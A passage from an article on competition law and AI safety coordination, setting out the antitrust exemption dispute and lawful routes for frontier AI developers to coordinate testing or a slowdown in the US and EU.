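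Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leaders wanted protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden. He said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce survey also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One expert said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

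The sceptics have a good case against a broad exemption, and companies seem to have asked for one. On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had requested one. Three weeks later, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption wide enough to cover a coordinated slowdown.

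With a narrow waiver, the Justice Department and the FTC would promise not to sue, but they couldn't stop a state or a customer from suing. The waiver Amodei described wouldn't have prevented four subscribers from going to court, though it might have reassured his lawyers about federal enforcement.

The White House Accord doesn't exempt its signatories from competition law. They agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", and the president signed too, but officials' approval gives no immunity unless Congress has authorised them to grant it. The Supreme Court said so in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), after oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices. Congress hasn't passed the Accord. Its text also makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which gives little support for a joint limit on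 speed. At their meetings, the companies can lawfully discuss a containment test, but they would need separate legal cover to discuss when each will train its next model.

### Lawful routes

Developers and governments have several ways to reduce the legal risk, and the ones that protect companies most need the most political support.

| Route | What it would take | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
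| Business review letter | Companies send the Justice Department a detailed plan, and it replies. | Makes a federal lawsuit unlikely, but doesn't bind states or customers |
| Talks under the Defense Production Act | The president finds a threat to national defence, and officials convene the companies. | Gives companies a defence in court for what they do under the approved agreement |
| Statutory exemption | Congress changes competition law. | Whatever Congress lists |
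| Legal duty to test or wait | Congress or a state passes a safety law. | Companies obey the law and need no agreement with one another |

A business review letter from the US Justice Department would suit a shared incident database or a common test. The companies would have to describe who could join, what information they would exchange and how they would avoid sharing commercial plans. These letters can take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised answers within seven days. No developer appears to have obtained such a letter for AI safety. The department would be much less likely to approve a plan to slow AI development, since it would have to say that it didn't object to competitors limiting output.

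General guidance would help companies that don't want to submit a plan. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since asked the public what should replace them. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering an update to the 2014 statement on cyber threats. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already let companies coordinate more than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of sharing warnings, but a Mondaq article doubts that a statement like the 2014 one would settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

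Government-convened talks protect companies from competition law only if a statute provides for it. The Defense Production Act has such a provision, which the government used in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that a less restrictive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts for up to five years unless the government renews it. AI agents that attack critical infrastructure might count as a threat to national defence, but President Trump, who has called this danger a hoax, would have to recognise it.

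The European Commission has more freedom to start such talks. According to Fladgate, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support pacing. The Commission also enforces European competition law, so it could tell the companies informally which proposals it considered lawful, though this guidance wouldn't protect them in an American court.

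Congress could write a narrow exemption. Felstead suggests amending the joint research law to allow a pause when a model shows a specified danger, with a time limit and public review. One expert in the Chamber's survey feared that Congress would lock in rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and preferred agency guidance because it is easier to withdraw. An expiry date would partly answer that objection.

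It would be simpler if a statute required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, because the companies that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported in late October that the proposal hadn't moved forward.

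A state could act sooner. Under the doctrine from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal competition law doesn't prevent a state from replacing competition with its own regulation. If private companies carry out the policy, the state must have clearly chosen to restrict competition and must actively supervise them. California could therefore let developers agree on a waiting period, but only if state officials reviewed the terms themselves and had the power to change them.
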